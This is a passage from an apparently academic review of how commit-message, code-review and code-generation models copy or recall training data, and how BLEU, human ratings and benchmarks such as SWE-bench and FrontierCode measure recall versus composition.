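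Copying from the retrieved example can also introduce errors. Xiong and colleagues examined 220 of CoRaCMG's low-scoring messages and found that some contained issue numbers, variable names or class names copied from the example that had nothing to do with the new diff. In others, the model had copied the purpose of a change that only looked similar. The researchers don't say how many messages had each problem.

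Meng and colleagues used attention scores to examine how RARe produced one comment. The reviewer wanted a check that `asyncTask.getTaskId()` was not null, and the retrieved comment already contained that check. RARe instead asked for a check on `volume.getAsyncTask()`, whose result the code already checked. The scores were high for both the retrieved comment and the new code. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model combined the two instead of simply copying, but combining them produced a worse comment than the one retrieved.

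Deliberately changing the neighbour would give clearer evidence of whether the model copies or adapts it. Researchers could replace a class name in the retrieved message with one that fits neither diff and count how often it appears in the output. They could also pair the new diff with a neighbour that makes the reverse change, as in the "Revert" example, and see whether the model corrects the direction. A model that mainly copies would repeat the planted name and the wrong direction instead of following the new diff.

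## Human ratings and studies of the metrics

Most of the results so far come from scores that compare an output with a single reference. A copied commit message can score well because it describes the new change correctly, or only because developers on the same project phrase their messages alike. People who read the message alongside the code can tell the difference, but researchers have seldom asked them to rate copied messages, and the few existing ratings measure different things.

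### How a single reference helps copying

Suppose a developer describes a change as "chore: remove unused hash function", and a retrieval baseline copies "chore: remove unused test file" from an earlier commit in the project. The copied message is wrong about what was removed, but four of its six tokens match (the colon counts as one) and it scores 50.8 on BLEU-4. A generative model's correct message, "Delete the hash function nobody calls", scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the developer's. A BLEU-4 variant that adds one to most of the n-gram counts gives the copied message 60.4 and the generated one 27.3.

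The copied message often comes from the same project as the reference, and perhaps from the same person. A second reference by someone with different habits would narrow the gap, but the data sets contain only the message the developer wrote.

Poor references raise the scores of copied messages even further, because developers often repeat uninformative messages word for word. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a developer corrected a link in the Czech version of a program and wrote only "Update urls.js". GPT-3.5-Turbo's message for the same change, "Fix wrong URL for Adobe third party in Czech version", shares no words with the developer's. Tian and colleagues, whom Wu and colleagues cite, found quality problems in 44 percent of the messages from five open-source projects.

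A system can also raise its BLEU score on code comments a good deal by getting a few stock phrases right. Gros and colleagues replaced up to 100 of the most frequent three-word sequences in the references with random tokens and recalculated BLEU, which generally fell further for code comments than for news translations. In contrast, replacing single words mostly lowered the translation scores more.

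### Doctoral students rate NNGen

Liu and colleagues asked six doctoral students with one to four years of industrial Java experience to rate the messages that NNGen and the translation-style network produced for 200 commits from the cleaned data. Three students rated each commit without knowing which system had produced which message. The scale ran from 0 (no similarity to the reference) to 4 (the same meaning).

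| Rating | Network | NNGen |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–1) | 63.8% | 57.9% |
| Medium (2) | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| High (3–4) | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Mean score | 1.34 | 1.46 |

Most ratings were low for both systems. NNGen had only two or three more high ratings than the network out of 600, so nearly all of its lead came from more medium ratings and fewer low ones. Liu and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant (p = 0.01). If they treated the three ratings of each commit as independent, they overstated the certainty of this result.

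A message can earn a medium rating just for being on the same topic as the reference. In the scoring guide, "increased heap 5 - > 10" earns a 2 when the reference is "reduce the heap to 14 for jenkins", because both messages are about the size of the heap (an area of memory). A retrieval baseline could therefore earn a 2 by copying the message from an earlier change to the same setting, even if that message describes the opposite change.

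Some of the network's higher ratings mean just as little. In 20 of the 30 commits where it scored higher than NNGen, it got only the opening verb right. For example, one reference described adding `getAuthenticationDetailsSource()`. The network wrote "Added getter for authoritiesPopulator" and scored 1, while NNGen wrote about an empty layout and scored 0.

Liu and colleagues showed the students the diff but asked them to rate how similar each message was to the reference, not how well it described the change. A correct and more informative message could therefore get a low rating when the reference was poor. The ratings suggest that NNGen's lead over this network was not just a result of scoring by word overlap, but they can't show whether developers would have found either system useful.

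### Review comments sorted by hand

Hong and Baik came closer to measuring usefulness by sorting comments on the 100 Java functions that Tufano and colleagues had examined by hand into four groups. One group, alternative solutions, contains useful suggestions that the reviewer did not make. The combined model is CodeT5+ with retrieved examples.

| Judgement | CommentFinder | Tufano and colleagues' T5 | Combined model |
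|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Same meaning | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| Alternative solution | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 57 | 54 | 50 |

CommentFinder, which copies comments, had about three times as many exact matches as the T5 model on the full test set. In the human-rated sample, it had three more incorrect comments than the T5 model. That difference is far too small to show that the T5 model is better, but it doesn't support CommentFinder's large lead in exact matches either. Only 4 of CommentFinder's 43 acceptable comments were exact matches, and none of the T5 model's 46 were.

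The combined model's advantage over CommentFinder is also uncertain. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, a gap of at least seven comments in 100 would arise by chance about a third of the time.

Hong and Baik don't say how many people sorted the comments or who they were, and the categories leave a lot to judgement. For example, the answer "Braces" to the function with the unexplained 2 counted as an alternative solution.

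### Higher BLEU, lower ratings

Wu and colleagues asked three people, a mix of postgraduates and industry professionals, to rate messages for 100 commits from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The messages came from the developers, from COME and from two large language models that had sixteen similar examples in their prompts. The table gives the results for the 50 commits from MCMD, the older collection.

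| Source of the message | Informativeness | Conciseness | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (the references) | 3.55 | 3.98 | 4.31 |
| COME | 3.15 | 4.37 | 4.09 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.08 | 4.59 | 4.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 4.05 | 4.44 | 4.69 |

COME scored 7 BLEU points higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on MCMD, but the raters found COME's messages much less informative. They also rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's messages above the developers' own. On the other 50 commits, from the newer collection, informativeness was 3.16 for COME, 3.99 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.65 for the developers. Wu and colleagues say the ratings conflict with BLEU because COME learned to reproduce the poor messages in its training data.

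The choice of commits may explain part of it. To get a varied sample, they sorted each test set into 50 clusters and took one commit from each, so a large cluster of routine commits counted the same as a small cluster of unusual ones. But COME's lead in BLEU is averaged over the whole test set, where routine commits count in proportion to their number.

The study also provides little evidence about pure copying, because the raters saw no messages from NNGen. COME copies some of its messages and generates others, and the ratings don't separate the two.

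An experiment described in *CoRaCMG*, by Xiong and colleagues, also casts doubt on the references. People chose the best of several messages for each of 366 commits, and picked the developer's own only 13.1 percent of the time. How bad this is depends on the number of candidates, since eight equally good messages would each be chosen 12.5 percent of the time.

For *CAMGen*, Xiong and colleagues had people rate NNGen. Two doctoral students and an industry developer scored messages from 0 to 4 for 50 Apache commits, without knowing the source of each message. They could browse the project's code before and after each change. They rated how fully a message described the main change, how well it explained the reason and the effects, how concise it was, and how readable it was.

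| Quality | NNGen | CoRec | CCT5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, diff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 2.65 |
| Reason | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.01 | 2.30 |
| Effects | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 2.48 |
| Conciseness | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.53 | 2.82 |
| Readability | 1.55 | 1.28 | 2.63 | 3.68 |

NNGen could score 0.39 if one message in ten described the change fully and the other nine did not describe it at all. It could search other commits from the same projects, so it had access to their house style, but this did not make its messages acceptable. CCT5 had a higher BLEU score than DeepSeek-V3.2 in all three languages but lower ratings in every row, the same reversal that Wu and colleagues found with COME.

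NNGen's low score for readability is odd, because developers wrote every sentence it copies. In the other study, raters gave developers' messages 4.31 out of 5 for much the same quality. The *CAMGen* raters probably gave irrelevant messages lower scores on all five measures, so the five ratings aren't independent evidence.

Fifty commits are enough to establish gaps this large, but three raters can't represent developers in general. The raters discussed their larger disagreements before settling on final scores, and even after that the average correlation between two raters was only 0.61 to 0.66.

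### How closely the metrics follow the raters

Wu and colleagues also compared each automatic score's ranking of the messages with their raters' ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the three qualities, the correlation was 0.25 for BLEU, 0.27 for METEOR and 0.23 for ROUGE-L. GPT-4, which scored each message from the diff without seeing the reference, reached 0.46. BLEU therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the raters' rankings and GPT-4 for about 21 percent, which are the squares of their correlations.

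If the calculation included the developers' own messages, their inclusion alone would have lowered BLEU's correlation, since a reference always scores perfectly against itself. GPT-4's ratings correlated best with the human ratings on informativeness (0.59) and worst on conciseness (0.32). They might have been biased towards GPT-3.5-Turbo, another OpenAI model, but there is no clear sign of this. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's messages slightly more informative than DeepSeek-V2-Chat's on the older commits and slightly less on the newer ones.

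BLEU can still be useful for comparing systems even if it correlates only weakly with human ratings of single messages, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of messages. But its credit for copied phrasing consistently favours systems that copy, and a larger test set does not remove that bias.

To find out why good models sometimes score badly, Wu and colleagues examined 200 messages that had scored zero on every metric, all written by the two best language models. They judged 58.5 percent of the messages correct. This included 36 percent where the reference contained little useful information and 22.5 percent where the model had used different words or improved on the reference.

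The remaining 83 messages were wrong. By subtraction, 33 of these errors came from the examples in the prompt, which had poor messages or diffs that were not very similar. Without examples, the model wrote a good message in all 33 cases. A retrieval baseline would probably have returned one of those unsuitable messages unchanged. These figures apply only to messages that scored zero, so they don't measure how often BLEU is wrong overall.

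Tsvetkov and colleagues tested how well automatic metrics reflect the editing a generated commit message needs. According to the *CAMGen* paper, they collected messages written by GPT-4 together with versions that experts had edited until they were fit to submit. They then had GPT-4 Turbo imitate the experts to produce more pairs. They used the number of edits to measure quality and checked which automatic score, calculated against a separate reference, correlated with it most closely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, had the strongest correlation. BLEU and METEOR were only weakly related to the amount of editing.

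Edit distance may have had a built-in advantage, because a long message needs many edits to match either the expert's version or the reference. Message length alone could therefore produce some of the correlation. Part of the data also reflects how GPT-4 Turbo edits rather than how people do.

### One name for several scores

BLEU scores also depend on the program that calculates them. When Gros and colleagues scored their pairs of comments from one class with seven versions of BLEU, the results differed by up to 3.6 points. On FunCom2, one of the data sets they examined, the published scores of three neural models are within 1.2 points of each other. A researcher who used a different version of BLEU than an earlier paper did could report an improvement several times that size without having a better model.

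BLEU scores also depend on how the text is split into tokens. Gros and colleagues compare "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". If only spaces separate tokens, each text has three tokens, and the two share a sequence of two. If each bracket is also a token, each text has five, and they share a sequence of four. Separating the brackets raises the score by more than 15 points on one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 on another. Without any correction for missing matches, the score rises from 0 to 66.9.

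Scoring copied and generated outputs with the same program avoids this problem within a study, but copied phrasing still has an advantage under every version.

### House style as something users want

One can object that house style is part of a good commit message, so BLEU should give credit for familiar phrasing. A team may want every message to start with "chore:" or an issue label, and a developer has to add the prefix if it is missing. Hong and Baik make a similar point about code review, which depends on a project's own conventions and stylistic guidelines.

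The ratings don't show how much it matters that a message follows its project's conventions. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues asked about this, and the *CAMGen* guide explicitly did not require a particular format. Raters from outside a project may also not know its conventions and so undervalue a message that follows them.

*CAMGen* tests DeepSeek-V3.2 with either earlier commits and their messages, which show house style, or code from elsewhere in the project that serves the same function as the changed code, which helps with the content. On 1,000 commits, the earlier commits raised BLEU by 2.4 points and the related code raised it by 1.0. On the 50 rated commits, the related code helped more, raising the rating for describing the main change by 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the earlier commits. The earlier commits did improve the messages, but BLEU overstated their value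 relative to the related code.

House style also matters much less when the rest of the message is wrong. A developer can add a missing label to a correct message in seconds, but must rewrite a false message even if it opens in the house style. Counting edits, as Tsvetkov and colleagues did, would measure style and content by the same standard. Their experts edited only GPT-4's messages, so the study doesn't show how much work a copied message would need.

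## Tests of whether large language models recall or compose code

Comparing a large language model with a retrieval baseline is a weaker test of whether the model is recalling its output than the same comparison was for earlier networks. NNGen searched the same roughly 26,000 commits that Jiang and colleagues' network had learned from. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) reports that Llama 3 learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, about 17 percent of them code. Most developers don't release their training data, so outside researchers can't build a baseline that searches it. When a model beats a baseline that searches a small task data set, as DeepSeek-V3.2 beat NNGen on the Apache commits, it may have composed a better answer or recalled one that wasn't in the baseline's data. Researchers have therefore turned to more direct tests of what models can recall,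 mostly using code rather than text about code.

### Writing well-known algorithms from memory

Maveli and colleagues asked 15 models to write programs for 77 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network. They chose algorithms that appear in many public repositories, so each model had almost certainly been trained on implementations of them. Their benchmark, AlgoREval, has 599 problems in seven programming languages. Each prompt names the algorithm and gives the required form of the program and a test input, but no example code. A program passes if it prints the expected output for that input.

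They interpret a correct program as retrieval, meaning that the model reconstructed an algorithm from knowledge stored in its weights, even if it never saw the algorithm in that form. This is much broader than lookup. They call replaying a training example almost word for word "recitation", which is closer to lookup.

Pass rates ranged from 12.9 percent for CodeLlama-34B to 88.0 percent for gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Maveli and colleagues report an overall rate of 41.2 percent for all 15 models, but this is the average of only the 13 with downloadable weights. Including the other two, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, raises it to 45.5 percent. Much stronger models are now available.

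To check for recitation, Maveli and colleagues compared the models' programs for 25 of the problems. None of the 2,625 pairs were identical, and their average textual similarity was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another comparison, 80 percent of 2,215 pairs used the same underlying approach. The researchers conclude that the models remember the same algorithms but express them independently.

However, they compared the programs only with each other, not with any training data. Each model could have copied a different public implementation, in which case no two programs would match. The shared approach is also weak evidence, because the prompt specifies which algorithm to use.

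A timing test has a similar problem. Ten models wrote programs for Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Four of the programs slowed down on larger networks at about the same rate as one existing implementation, and the other six at about the same rate as a slower one. Maveli and colleagues consider this consistent with retrieval of two different implementations. But Prim's algorithm has only a few sensible implementations, so a program composed from scratch would probably match one of them too.

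In a smaller but more informative experiment, Maveli and colleagues described six algorithms from outside the benchmark to gpt-oss-20B. The model wrote correct programs in 85 to 92 percent of attempts, whether the description came with the right name, a wrong name, an invented name or no name. When they kept the right name but changed one rule in the description, only 13 percent of the programs still gave the original algorithm's results.

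A retrieval baseline would probably have returned the standard program, since the name and most of the description still pointed to it. The fall to 13 percent is therefore evidence that this model did more than lookup. That evidence would be stronger if Maveli and colleagues had also checked whether the programs followed the changed rule, because some may have been broken. For one of the six algorithms, however, 75 percent of the programs still gave the original results, as they would if the model had ignored the change.

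Maveli and colleagues also tried adding a GitHub implementation of the same algorithm to the prompt. The average pass rate of the 13 models hardly changed, from 41.2 to 40.9 percent. On the 219 problems with the lowest pass rates, it rose from 12.9 to 16.9 percent, though problems selected for low scores are likely to improve somewhat by chance. If the models had failed mainly because they couldn't recall the algorithm, we would expect a larger gain. They may instead have had trouble fitting it to the required language and input format. But the test was incomplete, because 168 of the 599 problems had no matching implementation and the prompts for the others included at most 80 lines of one.

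Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output alone can't show whether the model retrieved a solution or worked it out by reasoning, which they call synthesis. Their results show how reliably these models produce familiar algorithms, but little about how they do it.

### Searching public training data

Some training collections are public, so researchers can search them much as a retrieval baseline would. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), Riddell, Ni and Cohan searched two of them, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. According to Maveli and colleagues, between 3.6 and 20.8 percent of the solutions appeared there almost word for word.

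Riddell and colleagues then tested three families of models trained on these collections. The models did much better on exercises with a similar solution in their training data, and neither the difficulty nor the length of the exercises explained the difference. A model that looked up solutions would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned from similar exercises and composed its own.

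A textual match can also be an accident. In *CIDR*, the files that the filter removed matched only ten benchmark tasks, mostly through short, common pieces of code rather than copied solutions. Other matches are clearly leaks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for finding exact strings in internet-scale collections, traced one SWE-bench entry to a web page that records proposed code changes. Exact searches miss reworded solutions, so the true overlap could be larger than these searches suggest.

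### How often models reproduce their training code

Finding a solution in the training data doesn't show that the model can reproduce it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested this with four open models whose developers had published both an earlier version and a later one trained further on code that researchers can inspect. Meeus and colleagues took up to 5,000 functions from each collection of this code. They gave both versions the line declaring each function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had them write the rest. If only the later version reproduced the function, they counted it as memorized.

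By this standard, the models had memorized 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the functions nearly verbatim (a BLEU score of at least 75). In one Python collection, the later version of OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6 percent of the functions, but the earlier version already reproduced 1.2 percent. Only 0.5 percent counted as memorized. The earlier version may have seen similar code, or the functions may have been easy to predict. Without the earlier version for comparison, the memorization rate would have seemed about three times as high.

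A retrieval baseline with these functions in its index would have reproduced nearly all of them, so the models were very poor at lookup, even for code they had trained on. This may not apply to routine code, because Meeus and colleagues kept only functions of 10 to 50 lines with distinctive logic, such as specific business rules. The percentages also exclude anything the earlier version had already memorized.

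Models can also remember what a function does but write it differently. To detect this, Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent run the original and generated functions on about ten inputs. They counted a match if at least 80 percent of the results agreed. Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the functions matched in behaviour only for the later version and had a BLEU score below 75. Comparing text alone would have missed 92.2 percent of the functions that matched in behaviour.

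In one case, a function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of OLMo-3-32B reproduced the same logic in code organized so differently that its BLEU score was only 26, while the earlier version wrote something unrelated. The later version's output therefore combined recalled content with newly composed code. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that further training may also have improved the later version's general programming ability, which could explain some of the matches but can't easily explain the city-specific values.

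Repetition made both kinds of recall more likely. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced nearly verbatim had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce in either way. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 counterparts with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for those it didn't reproduce in either way. If the same holds for text about code, models should recall stock commit messages and review comments much more readily than unusual ones.

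### Bug fixes that models remember

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers have checked. An agent receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a patch that fixes the problem. The patch is accepted if it passes tests that the agent can't see. The problems come from 12 popular Python projects whose code and past fixes are public.

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced reference patches or exact details of the descriptions for some problems. Gemini reproduced one patch from the problem's identifier alone. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, so the examples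 show that recall happens but not how common it is.

A model can recall the lines of a patch but put them in the wrong place. In one problem, Django, a framework for building websites, searched its database for a user even when no username had been supplied. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that the developers had added, and OpenAI calls this the exact patch. But the model put them at the start of the function, while the developers put them after the code that looks for the username under another label, such as `email`. The model's version would therefore stop before finding a username supplied under such a label.

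In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much recall affects scores by disguising the projects. Their program rewords the problem description, renames the project's files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders the code within files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing what it does. The table shows the percentage of problems that four models solved.

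| Model | Original project | Disguised project | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

Gemini's score may have fallen further partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems that showed the strongest signs of having leaked into training data. They also tested each change separately on the other three models. Renaming alone lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the description lowered them by at most 2.0.

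New names might make a project harder to understand even for someone who has never seen it, especially when a class that handles database queries has "Ledger" in its name. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that appeared after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make the problems themselves much harder, but the test is small. If the disguise had lowered the model's score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 problems instead of 19, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

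The fall in scores also doesn't directly measure recall of patches, because an agent that has learned where Django keeps its field definitions can find a bug faster and still write the fix itself. For the two models Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80 percent of the additional actions in disguised projects went into exploring the code. In one Django problem, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

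The models may still have recognized some of the problems in the disguised projects, so we also cannot assume that they composed every fix they produced there. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues revealed each problem description piece by piece, without showing any of the project's code. Every model recalled specific patch content or test details for more than 18 percent of the problems.

The gap between GPT-5.4-mini's 46.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and its 17.27 percent on the newer problems is not a reliable estimate of memorization, because the newer problems may be harder. In Wu and colleagues' commit-message test, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored much higher on commits made after its training data ended than on older ones, which shows that a change of data can greatly affect scores.

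### Tasks that an unadapted copy should fail

A patch for one problem will rarely solve another. It changes particular lines in particular files, so it often can't be applied elsewhere, and the new problem's tests check for the behaviour that problem requires. Tests that run the code are therefore much better than BLEU at exposing a patch copied from a similar problem, but they don't expose recall of the reference patch for the same problem, because that patch passes every test.

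None of these bug-fixing studies reports the score an agent would get by submitting the patch from the most similar past problem. The score would presumably be close to zero, except where developers made the same fix in several versions of a project. Still, this baseline would take little compute, and a higher score would indicate either repeated fixes or tests that check too little.

Weak tests can let an incomplete fix pass, which is a known problem. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less recall and no complete patch reproduced verbatim. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were faulty. In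 9.4 percent of the tasks, human reviewers identified the main fault as tests that covered too little of the requested change.

FrontierCode is stricter because it measures whether a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, would accept the patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria. A patch can fail because it doesn't solve the problem, breaks something else or changes unrelated files. Any tests the agent adds must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The maintainers also try to pass each task with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and tighten the criteria if they succeed.

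Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private, so models are unlikely to have trained on the task descriptions. But the maintainers took some of the tasks from past changes to their projects, and those changes may be public, so a model could still have seen the code that solved a task.

In June 2026 the best model on FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on a later version, FrontierCode 2.0, which isn't directly comparable. That was the best result in the comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). A patch copied from a different task would almost certainly fail under either version, so these scores are good evidence that models can at least adapt what they have learned to a new project's requirements.

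Proofs of open problems are clearer evidence of composition, because there is no stored answer to copy. An Anthropic model found the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), which refuted a long-standing assumption about how fast a computer can find three numbers that add up to zero. But a model that can compose a proof may still recall a stock answer when it has one. The training data may contain thousands of suitable answers for a routine commit message or test assertion, so we can't tell from a correct output whether the model composed or recalled it.
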